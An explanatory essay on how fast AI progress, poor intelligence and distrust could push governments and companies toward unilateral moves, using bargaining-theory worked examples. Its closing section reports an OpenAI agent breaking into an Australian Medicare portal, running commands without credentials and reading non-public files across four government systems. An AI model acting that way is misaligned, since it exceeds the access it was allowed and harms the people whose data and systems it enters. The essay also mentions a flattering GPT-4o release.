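# How rapid progress and uncertainty push actors toward risky unilateral AI action

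## What counts as a drastic unilateral move in AI, and who could make one?

A unilateral move in artificial intelligence (AI) is an action that one government or company takes without the agreement of others, even though it affects them greatly. Examples include sabotaging a rival's data centre and releasing a powerful system before anyone knows whether it is safe. Researchers who study arms races and those who study AI safety both worry that competition could push someone into such a move. The technology improves quickly, outsiders struggle to measure it, and the leading governments and companies distrust one another.

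Suppose a country's intelligence service warns its leader that a rival state will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, within a year. The only evidence is a manager's remark, passed on by an informant, and a new data centre that is drawing more power than its owner's business seems to need. The analysts disagree about both, but they agree that any countermeasure needs months to take effect, so the leader must choose within weeks. Waiting may leave the country permanently weaker if the warning is right, but acting may start a war over a customer-service data centre if it is wrong.

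### Why the prize looks so large

Experts disagree on what AGI is and when it will come. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the threshold at the level of the most competent humans. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) offer several other definitions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. One contributor, Karl Mueller, counts only systems that can also improve themselves without human help. Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps assumes it will take 15 to 30 years.

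Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. The legal definition stayed the same, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. A US document about super intelligence may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot, which could mislead a foreign analyst searching such documents for signs of a breakthrough.

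Most technologies offer some first-mover advantage, the benefit an actor gets from reaching a capability before its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that actors would race all-out to AGI because they expect its first-mover advantage to be "overwhelming and enduring". People who expect such an advantage think AGI will bring military and cyber attacks that no one can block, defences that stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating politics in rival countries.

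A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that if AGI gave such an advantage, whoever controlled it could use it for world domination. The usual explanation of how a modest lead becomes decisive is that AI accelerates AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of AI engineers, each generation speeds up the development of the next. Rendall and colleagues describe how this feedback could end in an "intelligence explosion" in which one state reaches superintelligence before its rivals can respond.

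James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, thinks this story exaggerates what AGI could do against a nuclear-armed state. Such a state can hide its weapons, move them at random and surround them with decoys, and an attacker cannot test a disarming strike in advance. Even a country with a vastly better arms industry could not safely invade North Korea. This is a strong argument against conquest, but it won't fully reassure the leader in the hypothetical, who acts on what advisers believe the rival could do. Mueller argues that such beliefs matter more for stability than how close AGI really is.

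### The moves

**Sabotage or attack.** In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller says the targets could include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models, and the people who build or finance them. The means include missiles, cyberattacks and assassination. Some, such as cyberattacks, put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk. But if the victim learns who was responsible, it could retaliate even after rebuilding what it lost, and that could lead to a larger war. Experts disagree about whether states would go this far, and about whether the threat of sabotage could deter a bid for AI dominance, which is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

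The attack in the hypothetical would be preventive. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, describes preventive attack as a choice to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the attacker expects the military balance to shift in the enemy's favour. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, is a classic example. An attack is pre-emptive when the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike and that it is better to strike first. The standard case is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which began the Six-Day War. International law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence but usually not a preventive one. Writers on AI often blur the two. Brundage, for example, uses "preemptive war" to mean a war to stop a rival from acquiring a future capability, which is preventive in RAND's terms.

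According to RAND, two things make striking first attractive: certainty that the enemy will otherwise attack, and a large benefit from going first. The leader with the thin intelligence report can't be sure of either. But the leader does know that a rival with AGI could not easily make a believable promise never to exploit it, which is the commitment problem. The side that is ahead can also be tempted to strike. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

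One drastic move a government could make alone is a crash national programme to build AGI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, a proposal that Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that many Americans already see a race. Because a government needs no foreign permission to spend money at home, the programme can look harmless to the people who start it, but to other states it looks like a rush to build a weapon. This is the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state feel safer make another feel less safe. Kreps, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders cannot count models as they count missiles, and they assume the worst when they cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A later government can cancel the programme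 but will have more trouble reassuring other states, since Mueller's rule of thumb is that reputations change slowly and that restraint may not shift them very far.

**Taking control of a private developer.** Private companies lead AI development in the United States, so a president who wanted AGI in state hands could take over a company or seize its models without the consent of its owners or any foreign government. A successor could return the shares, but state agencies would keep what they had learned, and engineers who resigned in protest might not come back. The effect could be sharper abroad than at home. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI that a private laboratory has built. That doubt gives Beijing one reason to stay calm, and a takeover would remove it.

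**Cutting a rival off from chips.** Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI. Very few companies can make the best chips. In Kreps and colleagues, Brundage lists Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. A government that wants to cut off this supply needs help from the countries where these firms are based, so the move is less unilateral than the others, though the target still has no say. The target would naturally respond by building its own chip industry. Brundage expects China's share of production to grow, and warns that two separate supply chains could make the world's compute harder to track and give both sides less reason to negotiate. Lifting the ban later would not restore the target's dependence on foreign chips. Taiwan adds another danger, because it makes a large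 share of advanced chips and China disputes its status.

**Deploying a system early, with less testing,** is the drastic move most open to a company, although an army could make it too. The company decides alone, while users and bystanders carry much of the risk. Whether it can reverse the decision depends on how it released the system. OpenAI could roll back a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, because the model ran on a service OpenAI controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, cannot recall the copies strangers have downloaded. Withdrawing a system also cannot undo a cyberattack it has already helped someone carry out.

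Brundage reports that by 2025 leading companies were giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did so, which makes each company's caution depend on that of the others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a broader and stronger claim, that competition over AGI creates incentives that "systematically undermine safety".

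### The actors in late 2026

American companies build the strongest models on public sale. According to Stanciuc, six technology leaders signed the "super intelligence" document alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Their government also describes AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

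The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, all of which appear in the survey of open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run) in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026). Mueller describes China's AI sector as more centrally controlled than the American one, which would make some of the moves above easier for Beijing to order, but it is less clear that Beijing wants to. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller suggests China might follow a "fast follower" strategy, letting the Americans get there first and then trying to put the technology to better use. Under that strategy, sabotage would destroy the technology that Chinese spies were trying to copy.

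Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses task length to track the pace of AI progress. It looks at the tasks a model can complete at least half the time and measures their length by how long a skilled person would need. For closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, this length doubles about every 5.5 months, which is roughly a 4.5-fold increase each year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, could handle tasks of about 12 hours. A year of growth at the same rate would bring that to more than 50 hours.

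Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. At the rate closed models' task lengths are doubling, when the best closed model can complete 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can complete tasks of about seven hours. By another measure, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and the American model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was more than half a year behind on cybersecurity, the skill that would matter most for sabotage.

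The American lead over China in AI is between three and seven months, depending on the test, and these figures cover only models that companies have released. How far a government should trust such estimates is a separate question. A rival could close a lead of a few months before a government finished hiring staff for a new ministry.

### Speed, evidence and intentions

Three separate things push the leader towards acting alone. Changing the hypothetical one piece at a time shows how they differ.

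If the leader had five years to decide instead of a few weeks, they could respond to the report by gathering better intelligence or opening talks. Rapid progress leaves no time for either. Brundage observes that the Cold War powers reached a fairly stable balance only after long work on doctrine, diplomacy and contacts between their militaries. In AI, the strategic position could change within weeks or months, and even a mistaken belief that it had changed would be enough to make leaders hurry.

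Even with the same deadline, the case for a strike would collapse if inspectors could show that the rival was ten years from AGI. Ambiguous information about capabilities is therefore a separate source of pressure, and Kreps considers it the main one. She thinks the uncertain years before AGI are more dangerous than its arrival, and that a faster race could be safer provided that rivals can follow one another's progress. Brundage holds that the speed itself is the danger. Kreps's argument depends heavily on rivals being open, and she concedes that a state that opens its work while its rival stays secret may lose ground. Without openness, a faster race only leaves states less time to interpret the same poor evidence.

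Better evidence about a rival's AI could also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, because they would know the rival's capabilities very well and fear how the rival meant to use them.

The leader may know exactly what its rival has and when it will have more, yet still be uncertain about the rival's intentions. Mueller notes that if Beijing were enthusiastic about American leadership in AI, the United States would not have to worry about a preventive attack from China, however far ahead it was. But a satellite photograph of a data centre reveals little about what its owner plans to do. Benign intentions can also turn hostile, and a leader that trusts the rival's present government still has to guess what the next one will intend.

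## Why can a fast shift in power make acting now look better than waiting?

A leader who knew exactly what a rival wanted could still have a reason to attack. This argument comes from the bargaining theory of war, which political scientists developed to explain why governments fight even though fighting is so expensive. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the theory its standard form three decades before he wrote about AGI.

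### Why states should prefer a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so both states would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war would produce. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player, which is $50 minus the $20 cost. Any split that gives each player more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is therefore better for both than fighting.

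Bargaining can still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each player is certain of victory, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because states have reasons to bluff and honesty can sometimes weaken their position. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than Russia believed. Russia would have had no reason to believe them if they had said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder. A government with a new AI-built cyberweapon would have the same difficulty, since demonstrating it could show the rival which vulnerability to patch.

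The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides agree about everything, including who would win. No court enforces agreements between states. A state that is about to become stronger can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger, it will have a strong incentive to demand more.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100 per period. Today counts as one period and the future as four, so the whole prize is worth 500. The first state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but its rival's AI programme will cut that chance to 20% from the next period onwards. A war reduces each side's payoff by 15, and the winner keeps the prize for good.

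If the first state attacks now, it can expect 60% of 500, minus the cost of 15, which comes to 285.

If the first state waits, the most the rival can give it today is the entire prize for this period, 100. After that, the rival will be stronger and will offer only as much as the first state could expect from fighting then, which is 20% of the remaining 400, minus 15, or 65. Waiting therefore yields at most 165, and attacking looks much better.

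The rival does not want this war, because it would get only 185 from it (40% of 500, minus 15). Both sides would be better off if the first state received 100 today and 200 over the rest of the future, leaving the other 200 to the rival. But the rival could get 305 by fighting once it was stronger, so it would not settle for 200. Both governments can see this today, so the first state cannot rely on the offer. Even if the rival kept only the 305 it could win by force and gave up everything else, the first state would end up with 195, far less than the 285 it would get by fighting now.

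The declining state in this example may have reason to act now even if its rival is not aggressive, it has not misjudged that rival, and it does not expect an attack. In Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other side has grown stronger. Fearon's historical case is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pushing too hard in the Balkans, but no one could have enforced the promise. Fearon doesn't think that fear of a stronger Russia alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk that it would not.

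In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) turned the argument into a general rule that bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows in a single step by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the rival's payoff from fighting rises by 120, from 185 today to 305 tomorrow, while peace saves only the two sides' combined war costs of 30.

Whether attacking looks better than waiting depends on the size and speed of the shift. If the first state's chance of winning fell only to 50%, a later war would be worth 185 to it, and waiting would yield 285, the same as attacking. Any smaller fall leaves room for a deal. If the chance still fell from 60% to 20%, but by ten percentage points per period, waiting would match attacking at the first step and be better at every later step, because the rival could compensate the first state in each period before growing stronger.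 A "period" here is the time two governments need to agree on a concession and deliver it.

The cost of war has a less smooth effect than one might expect. The table shows what happens as that cost rises when the first state's chance falls to 20%.

| Cost of war to the first state | Attack now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 285 | 165 |
| 80 | 220 | 100 |
| 150 | 150 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 250 | 50 | 100 |

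Raising the cost of war does not make peace more likely while that cost is at or below 80. A higher cost makes attacking less attractive, but it also weakens the threat that the state relies on to get a decent share later, and the two effects cancel out. Waiting is better than attacking only when the cost exceeds 200, two-fifths of the prize. Nuclear retaliation would easily cost that much.

Powell shows that the same rule applies when striking first improves a state's odds of winning. A state that keeps talking gives its enemy the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the enemy. The rule also covers disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights. Compute arguably belongs in this group, since a state that concedes chips will bargain from a weaker position later. States can usually settle such disputes in small steps, but war becomes a danger when one more concession would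 greatly increase the other side's chances of winning. This might happen if a rival were just short of the compute it needed for AI that improves itself.

### When the shift may never come

So far, the first state has known that the shift was coming. Suppose instead that it thinks the shift will happen only with probability *q*, and otherwise expects to keep its 60% chance of winning. If the shift doesn't happen, a later war would be worth 225 (60% of 400, minus 15), so waiting yields 325, while attacking now still yields 285.

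A needless attack therefore means a loss of 40, while failing to stop a real shift means a loss of 120. Because the second loss is three times the first, attacking has the lower expected loss once *q*, the probability that the shift is real, exceeds 25%.

If leaders estimate probabilities well and attack when they are just over 25% sure, about three in four attacks will be aimed at a threat that was not coming. This can happen without anyone panicking or misreading the evidence. The 40 includes only the attacker's own loss, not the victim's.

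The 25% threshold holds only if the rival gives up the whole prize today to keep the peace. If it gives up only 80, the threshold falls to 12.5%. If it gives up 60, the share that matches today's balance of power, any chance of a shift is enough to justify an attack. A government that believes its AI programme is harmless might see no reason to offer more than that share. A costlier war raises the threshold, but only after the cost passes 80. At 150 the state needs to be 44% sure of a shift, and at 190 it needs to be 80% sure.

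Uncertainty can also keep the peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a modelling paper in which states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, finds that the standard models predict too much war because they assume everyone sees the shift coming. Similarly, in the worked example, a shift that would certainly lead to war if it were 100% likely leaves room for peace if it is 20% likely.

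Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, studied what happens when the timing of a new weapon depends on luck. In their model, a state is most likely to attack when the expected shift in power is large, likely and lasting. A state whose rival is still far from success has little reason to go to war immediately, so it watches and waits. The rival may then succeed sooner than expected. Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before it tested an atomic bomb in 1949. President Truman had written to himself in 1946 that he should "drop one on Stalin", but US officials expected the Soviet programme to take much longer than it did.

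Waiting gives the rival a reason to hide its progress. If the watching state could see everything, it would attack just before the weapon was ready. If it can see nothing, it can only guess which of many years the weapon will be ready, and the danger may never look urgent enough to justify a war. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that chooses whether to invest in a nuclear programme and an opponent that sees its efforts only imperfectly. Chance determines when the programme advances and when the opponent finds out. The results include surprise weapons, crises over suspected progress and possibly "mistaken" preventive wars.

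*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) focuses on whether a weapons programme exists. It treats the programme as an investment that a state chooses to make and that takes time to produce a weapon. If the opponent can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the weapon is ready, so the state does not invest. The result is peace, however large the shift in power would have been. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present the finished weapon as a fait accompli. The opponent knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme.

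### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded Iraq because it suspected Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons, which would have protected him from any American attempt to remove him. In their account, the American government expected a war against an Iraq without nuclear weapons to be fairly easy, because it had won easily in 1991, and thought that deterring a nuclear-armed Iraq would be far harder.

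The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 made US officials doubt that the intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time. They also feared, on flimsy evidence, that Iraq might pass a bomb to terrorists. Saddam let United Nations inspectors back in, but their results were ambiguous. The United States wanted conclusive proof that Iraq had disarmed, did not get it, and invaded in March 2003. Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programmes to build them.

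Debs and Monteiro connect the decision with the "one percent doctrine", a view attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney that the United States should treat an unlikely but terrible danger as if it were certain. By the arithmetic above, acting on a 1% chance makes sense only if missing a real threat is at least 99 times as bad as fighting a needless war. Leaders who correctly judged the chance to be 1% and acted each time would fight a needless war in about 99 cases out of 100.

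North Korea is a useful comparison because it did have a nuclear weapons programme, yet the United States did not attack it. Debs and Monteiro offer two reasons. North Korea's conventional weapons could have done terrible damage to America's allies, and the United States already had so few options against North Korea that a bomb would have changed relatively little. In their model, both a more destructive war and a smaller shift in power favour waiting.

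David Lake, another political scientist, does not think that rational calculation explains the Iraq war. He argues that Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes, and that Saddam failed to see how determined the Americans were. Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam's strategy was risky but not irrational, and that poor information made war more likely. But they concede that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change the balance so much. This gap is serious because the case for attacking depends on that belief. The attacks of 2001 also changed how American leaders weighed the same risk, even though they provided no new information about Iraq's laboratories. The model explains how doubt about a weapons programme can lead to war, but we can't use it to judge whether the fear behind the decision was reasonable.

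### How well the model fits AI

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that the commitment problem significantly raises the risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence. Some of the assumptions behind this conclusion fit AI better than others.

**Speed** is the part of Powell's model that best fits AI. An intelligence explosion could shift the balance of power before two governments had agreed on a single concession, and in the model a sudden shift like that breaks a deal. If AI keeps improving quickly but its military effects are spread over many years, the situation would be more like the gradual version of the example, in which the rival can compensate the other side along the way.

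**Secrecy** applies partly to AI. The American and Chinese governments each know that the other country's companies are building advanced AI, but outsiders know much less about the progress of unreleased models. Bas and Coe model a similar situation, in which one state knows about another's programme but not how close it is to success. A secret government project would add the problem that Debs and Monteiro describe, in which a state doesn't know whether its rival has a programme at all.

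It is much less clear that **AI would change the odds of winning a war** enough to prompt an attack. In the example, a fall from 60% to 20% leads to an attack, while a fall to 55% does not. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a decisive strategic advantage would require the leading state to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would be technically very demanding. A rival could doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all three would be 12.5%, half the threshold in the example.

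But the last of these doubts may be weaker than it seems. Fearon's model only requires the stronger state to use its strength to get better terms, as most governments would, not to want conquest. A leader who worried about getting worse terms, and not just about survival, would count only the first two doubts and arrive at 25%, right at the threshold.

The harm a war would do is the best reason to expect restraint between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and that states might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. RAND's researchers consider the risk of a preventive attack over AI low.

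However, the decision depends on the loss a leader expects. Suppose nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 2,000, four times the value of the prize, but the leader thinks a covert cyberattack has only a 5% chance of provoking it. That adds 100 to the expected loss, for a total of 115. If the attack worked as well as a war, it would yield 185, compared with 100 for waiting. At a 10% chance of retaliation, waiting would be better. Nuclear weapons may therefore do less to deter an attack that seems unlikely to escalate, although such an attack may also achieve less. Bas and Coe note that a limited strike might have to be repeated, which lowers its value. A raid on a data centre would also leave the rival's researchers and most of their knowledge intact.

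Even if a lead in AI were temporary, because rivals would catch up or steal the technology, the state that held it would have a reason to use it quickly. Suppose the rival in the example becomes stronger for only one period, and then the odds return to today's. During that period it could get 305 by fighting, but at most 205 by waiting (100 immediately and 105 later). It would attack, and the first state, expecting this, has a reason to attack even earlier. Bas and Coe likewise find that the prospect of a later war can make states fight now. In New Zealand's Musket Wars of the early nineteenth century, Māori tribes that had just acquired guns attacked tribes that had none, partly to keep their advantage, Bas and Coe argue.

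A war could also start before anyone has AGI. In Bas and Coe's model, such a war is more likely when one side has a better chance of getting the new technology first. Their example is the Six-Day War, in which Israel's attack is the textbook case of pre-emption. They suggest that Egypt's fear of Israel's nuclear programme helped cause the crisis, though this reading is controversial. They also argue that war at this early stage is less likely when states cannot predict what the next technology will do, so uncertainty about what AGI would be good for may be reducing the risk of an early war.

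Whether acting now looks better than waiting depends on what leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it. A leader who thinks a dangerous shift has a 5% chance of happening will wait, at least if the rival offers generous terms. That belief could change within days if a rival's system did something no one could dismiss, such as breaking into a well-defended military network. The leader might then have to decide whether to act before intelligence agencies had worked out how far ahead the rival was.

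## Why is it hard to know how far ahead a rival is and what it intends?

An intelligence agency can estimate how many chips a rival country has bought or made, measure its data centres from satellite images, test every model its companies release and read the papers its researchers publish. But it can't test the models those companies keep to themselves, and it may never hear of a training method that gets more out of the same chips. Finding out how much of the rival's research is already done by AI is even harder, and that automation could turn a small lead into a large one.

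### Counting chips from orbit

The Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn by observation. Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it through commercial satellite images for the research group Epoch AI, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so they worked out how much power the servers could draw from the type, size and number of cooling units. They put the four buildings with dense cooling at 286 megawatts in total. Another zone had so few cooling towers that they ruled out powerful AI chips there, although its buildings looked much like the others. Water vapour above a tower and the blur of moving fans helped show that the site was running.

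To get from power to chips, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed a four-month delay between sale and installation. They estimated that there were about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, an almost fourfold range. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, but the uncertainty would matter a lot to a government that wanted to know whether a rival had enough compute for AI that improves itself.

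A country can also use chips abroad. In Kreps and colleagues, Brundage notes that one country may operate a data centre in another, and cites a news report of Chinese companies flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get round American chip controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which would require sellers to identify their buyers. Inspections or monitoring devices on chips could reveal more, if rivals agreed to them.

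Even an exact count of a rival's chips would not show what its researchers have learned to do with them, and satellite images cannot show this either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it.

### A jump that outsiders saw nine months late

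In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a rare look at its internal progress when Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen before.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for a trend in the loss (prediction error) of 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a breakpoint in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

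A foreign analyst would want to know what caused the jump. AI might have started to speed up AI research, in which case the curve could be an early sign of an intelligence explosion. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a more mundane explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research all at once and used computing power that had been idle. The jump would then be largely a one-off. Although gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely true, it fits the same curve and implies a much calmer 2027.

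METR had similar trouble explaining Anthropic's progress. It estimated that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark scores had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have less information than METR did.

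Pretraining loss also leaves out part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and pointed out that the measure doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and error. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A rival who had only the loss figures would have thought the two models about equally capable.

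The acceleration began in February, and OpenAI published its figures in late November. Outsiders could test the models OpenAI released in the meantime, but for nine months they lacked the data that showed the acceleration most clearly. That delay is longer than any of the usual estimates of America's lead over China. Outsiders got the data only because OpenAI chose to publish it, and Pachocki writes that the decision "took some consideration" because it would show competitors where the company stood. A secret government programme would have even less reason to publish.

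### Test scores and military power

Anyone can test a released model, but different tests give different answers. Open-weight models are a rough guide to China's position, and their lag is about twice as long in Barry's cybersecurity comparison for Epoch AI as in Raschka's general comparison. Both comparisons will underestimate a developer that holds back its best work.

The same figures can support opposite forecasts, giving an official in Washington grounds for either calm or alarm. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, which sounds stable. But it also estimates that the length of task open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months.

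China seems much further behind the United States in chips than in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that the comparison missed America's advantage in total compute. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model at once. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about a 25th as much compute as Nvidia. An American official who watches the models therefore sees a rival a few months behind and perhaps gaining, while a Chinese official who watches the chips sees a rival with an enormous advantage. Both could conclude from accurate data that waiting will weaken their position.

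None of these numbers measures what an army could do with a model. Even ordinary office work differs greatly from the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google had recorded in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Military use adds slow procurement, cautious commanders and an enemy who adapts. A model that excels at hacking tests may fail against a real air-defence network, and one with a middling score may happen to find a critical flaw.

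Rendall and colleagues expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power. They also note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that enemy hackers had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win, like the overconfident players in Fearon's $100 example.

### What is the project for?

Even if a government knew exactly what its rival had built, it would still have to work out why the rival built it. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities with few other uses. But civilian and military AI are so closely integrated that they often work in the same way, according to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's chapter in Kreps and colleagues. The data centre that trains a customer-service chatbot could also train a system for attacking power grids. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors would have to look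 so closely that they would learn the owner's military and commercial secrets.

Suppose two analysts study the same satellite photograph of a rival's new data centre. Before seeing it, both put the chance that the rival is running a crash programme to shift the balance of power at 20%, and both think such a programme would have a 90% chance of producing a data centre like this one. The first analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that ordinary commercial demand would have produced it anyway, so her estimate rises only to 22%. The second puts that chance at 40%, so his estimate rises to 36%. Under the 25% threshold from the earlier worked example, they would give opposite advice because they disagree about commercial demand for AI.

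Foreign governments may also mistake a company's project for a state's. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, surpassed the best human players at the board game Go. DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company, and no military had commissioned the program. But Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers "consistently drew connections" between DeepMind's abilities and American state power, treating the firm's capabilities as an extension of the state's.

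Chinese analysts had reason to assume close links between US AI companies and the government. Patell and Guest note that the US military has since awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. But a government can buy a capability without controlling the company that made it, so an analyst who assumes close links may be right about who will get to use a model and wrong about who decided to build it. This mistake matters because a company rushing to beat its competitors can look like a state rushing towards dominance. In her chapter, Kreps warns that corporate missteps could cause an escalation that no government had chosen. Americans can make the same mistake about China. Mueller describes its AI sector as more centrally controlled, which makes it tempting to assume that Beijing is behind every release by Alibaba or Moonshot.

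### An intrusion nobody ordered

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can act on computers by itself, broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reconstructs a timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. The agent used the public reporting page to run its instructions on the server without an account or password, and it reached four government systems in all.

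OpenAI noticed the intrusion only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after a separate incident. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff read it the next day, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint about how long OpenAI took.

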